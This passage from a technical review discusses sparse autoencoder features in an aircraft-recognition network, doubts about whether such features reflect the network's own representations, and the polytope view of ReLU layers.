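*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) studies ConvNeXt-Tiny, a recent convolutional network, trained to recognise 70 families of aircraft. It classifies 92.2% of test images correctly. Sharma took the output of the last stage just before pooling, which has 768 channels on a 7 × 7 grid, and trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on the vectors from each grid position. The autoencoder reproduced 99.8% of the variance in the test activations. This is a late layer, so the results provide little information about the middle of the network.

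Sharma examined the 50 image patches that activated each feature most and chose eight features for closer study:

| Main pattern | Most common family in the top 50 | Its share |
|---|---|---|
| Rear landing gear, sometimes engines | Boeing 737 | 100% |
| Rear landing gear strut and nearby parts | Dash 8 | 100% |
| Wing and areas near the engines | Boeing 747 | 100% |
| Struts between biplane wings | DH-82 | 98% |
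| Windows of business jets | Gulfstream | 90% |
| Cockpits of old warplanes | DHC-1 | 78% |
| Windows of airliners | Boeing 737 | 78% |
| Flap track fairings (housings under the wing), parts of the fuselage | A330 | 36% |

Several features combine an aircraft part with a class, so a search for parts and a search for classes could both find them. None responds to only a single part. The shares measure precision among the top patches, which can be misleading without recall, as the Monarch butterfly units showed. Sharma ranked patches rather than images, so several of the 50 patches may come from the same image.

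Two kinds of experiment tested whether these features matter to the classifier. Sharma either blurred the patch where a feature was strongest or set the feature to zero and passed the reconstructed activations on to the rest of the network. The effects of switching off a feature are relative to a reconstruction with all features intact:

| Change | Average fall in the correct class's score | Changed predictions |
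|---|---|---|
| Blur the selected patch | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.08 | 0.5% |
| Blur the selected patch and its neighbours | 4.50 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random patch and its neighbours | 1.07 | 4.5% |
| Switch off the feature at its strongest position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Switch off the feature at all 49 positions | 0.098 | 0% |
| Switch off a random feature at all positions | 0.000 | 0% |

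The features therefore point to regions that the classifier uses, but the classifier hardly depends on any single feature. The feature for flap track fairings shows this most clearly. Blurring the region around its strongest patch changed 54% of predictions, while removing the feature everywhere lowered the correct class's score by only 0.012. Blurring destroys all the information in a region, including the information that other features encode. Sharma suggests that the evidence for a class is spread over many features and positions, and proposes removing groups of related features as the next step.

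The controls may exaggerate both effects. Patches that strongly activate an aircraft feature are less likely to show sky than random patches are, so random patches on the aircraft itself would be a fairer comparison. A random feature is probably inactive in most images, and switching off an inactive feature changes nothing.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders more broadly, including to intermediate layers of vision encoders, and reports valid and interpretable features. Features from DINOv2, a Vision Transformer trained without labels, also performed competitively on images unlike the training data. However, useful features may not be the ones the network uses in its computation, and later studies have made this doubt more specific.

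### Whether the features belong to the network

A sparse autoencoder always returns a list of directions, whether or not the network uses them as separate features. Treating these directions as the network's own features relies on the linear representation hypothesis. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which activations are sums over many nearly perpendicular directions, each aligned with a concept people can understand. An autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately, using only a few directions at a time, even if those directions don't align with such concepts.

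Chiaburu and colleagues trained three types of autoencoder on patch vectors from DINOv2, SigLIP (a model trained on images and captions) and a standard Vision Transformer. The autoencoders reconstructed the vectors well, explaining 89% to 99% of the variance. To score how understandable a feature is, they had one model describe image patches in words and a language model infer from those descriptions what the feature responds to. The language model then used its explanation to predict the feature's strength in other images. The average correlation between predicted and true strengths ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, depending on the autoencoder, model and dataset. Most of the usual quality measures did not correlate strongly with one another or with this score.

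Low scores may partly reflect information lost in the descriptions, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge. In a small survey, the automatic scores had a correlation of 0.62 with scores based on people's predictions (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), but the survey covered only 14 images and two features. The disagreement among the measures is therefore more informative than the exact scores. Comparison with human labels avoids some of these problems. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* and found that lengthening the list of features can weaken its match with human concepts in CLIP and DINOv2.

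Artificial data offer a stricter check, because the true features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated vectors in 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, with about 20 present in each vector. When some features were much more common than others, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most common features. An autoencoder trained on an image classifier's activations could likewise miss a rare visual pattern that matters for one class.

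Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to their random starting point. On language-model activations, these scored 0.87 for interpretability, while fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90. In a test of targeted changes to the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that training found the model's own features. Repeating the comparison on an image classifier would show whether the problem extends to vision. It would also help to train several autoencoders from different random starts and keep only the features that recur, and to check whether removing related features together changes the classifier's predictions.

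### The polytope view

Black and colleagues question whether directions are the right basic unit. Layers that set negative values to zero are not linear, so the length of an activation vector can matter as well as its direction. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes $\max(x-1,0)$ from an activation $x$. It outputs 0 when $x=0.5$ and 1 when $x=2$, although both activations lie in the same direction.

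The activation vector at a given layer determines which later units are on and which are off. The boundaries between on and off divide the activation space into flat-sided regions called polytopes. Within each polytope, the rest of the network up to the class scores acts as a single affine map. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves for the input space that all inputs with the same pattern of active pieces form one convex polytope. $N$ on/off units can produce at most $2^N$ patterns. Black and colleagues write each pattern as a list of ones and zeros, called the spline code, and suggest that a feature may correspond to a group of neighbouring polytopes with similar codes.

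In this view, images of different classes should have more boundaries between them than images of the same class. Black and colleagues tested this in InceptionV1 by counting the positions at which two images' codes differ and dividing by the distance between their activation vectors:

$$\frac{\text{number of differences between the codes}}{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert}$$

Dividing by distance is necessary because vectors farther apart usually have more boundaries between them. The ratio was slightly higher for images of different classes than for images of the same class. This difference grew towards the output and did not appear in the untrained network. Black and colleagues explain the growth by shared low-level features. Two pictures of dogs may contain different lines and curves even though both show fur and a face, so many boundaries in early layers would separate patterns that have little to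 do with the class.

Other results favour directions over polytopes. Black and colleagues also extracted directions from InceptionV1 with non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes activations as sums of a few non-negative patterns, and most of these directions had a single theme across many regions. When they lengthened an activation vector, the predicted class often changed where there were few polytope boundaries, contrary to their expectations. They found a dense layer of boundaries only when they shortened the vector, about halfway to the origin. They say they are unsure whether the polytope view is worth its added complexity.

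One could test how well the spline codes reveal classes by fitting one classifier to the codes and another to the same layer's activation vectors, then comparing both on held-out images. The codes come from later units, so they may do better only because the later layers have already processed the image. A fair comparison would also include a classifier fitted to those layers' activations.
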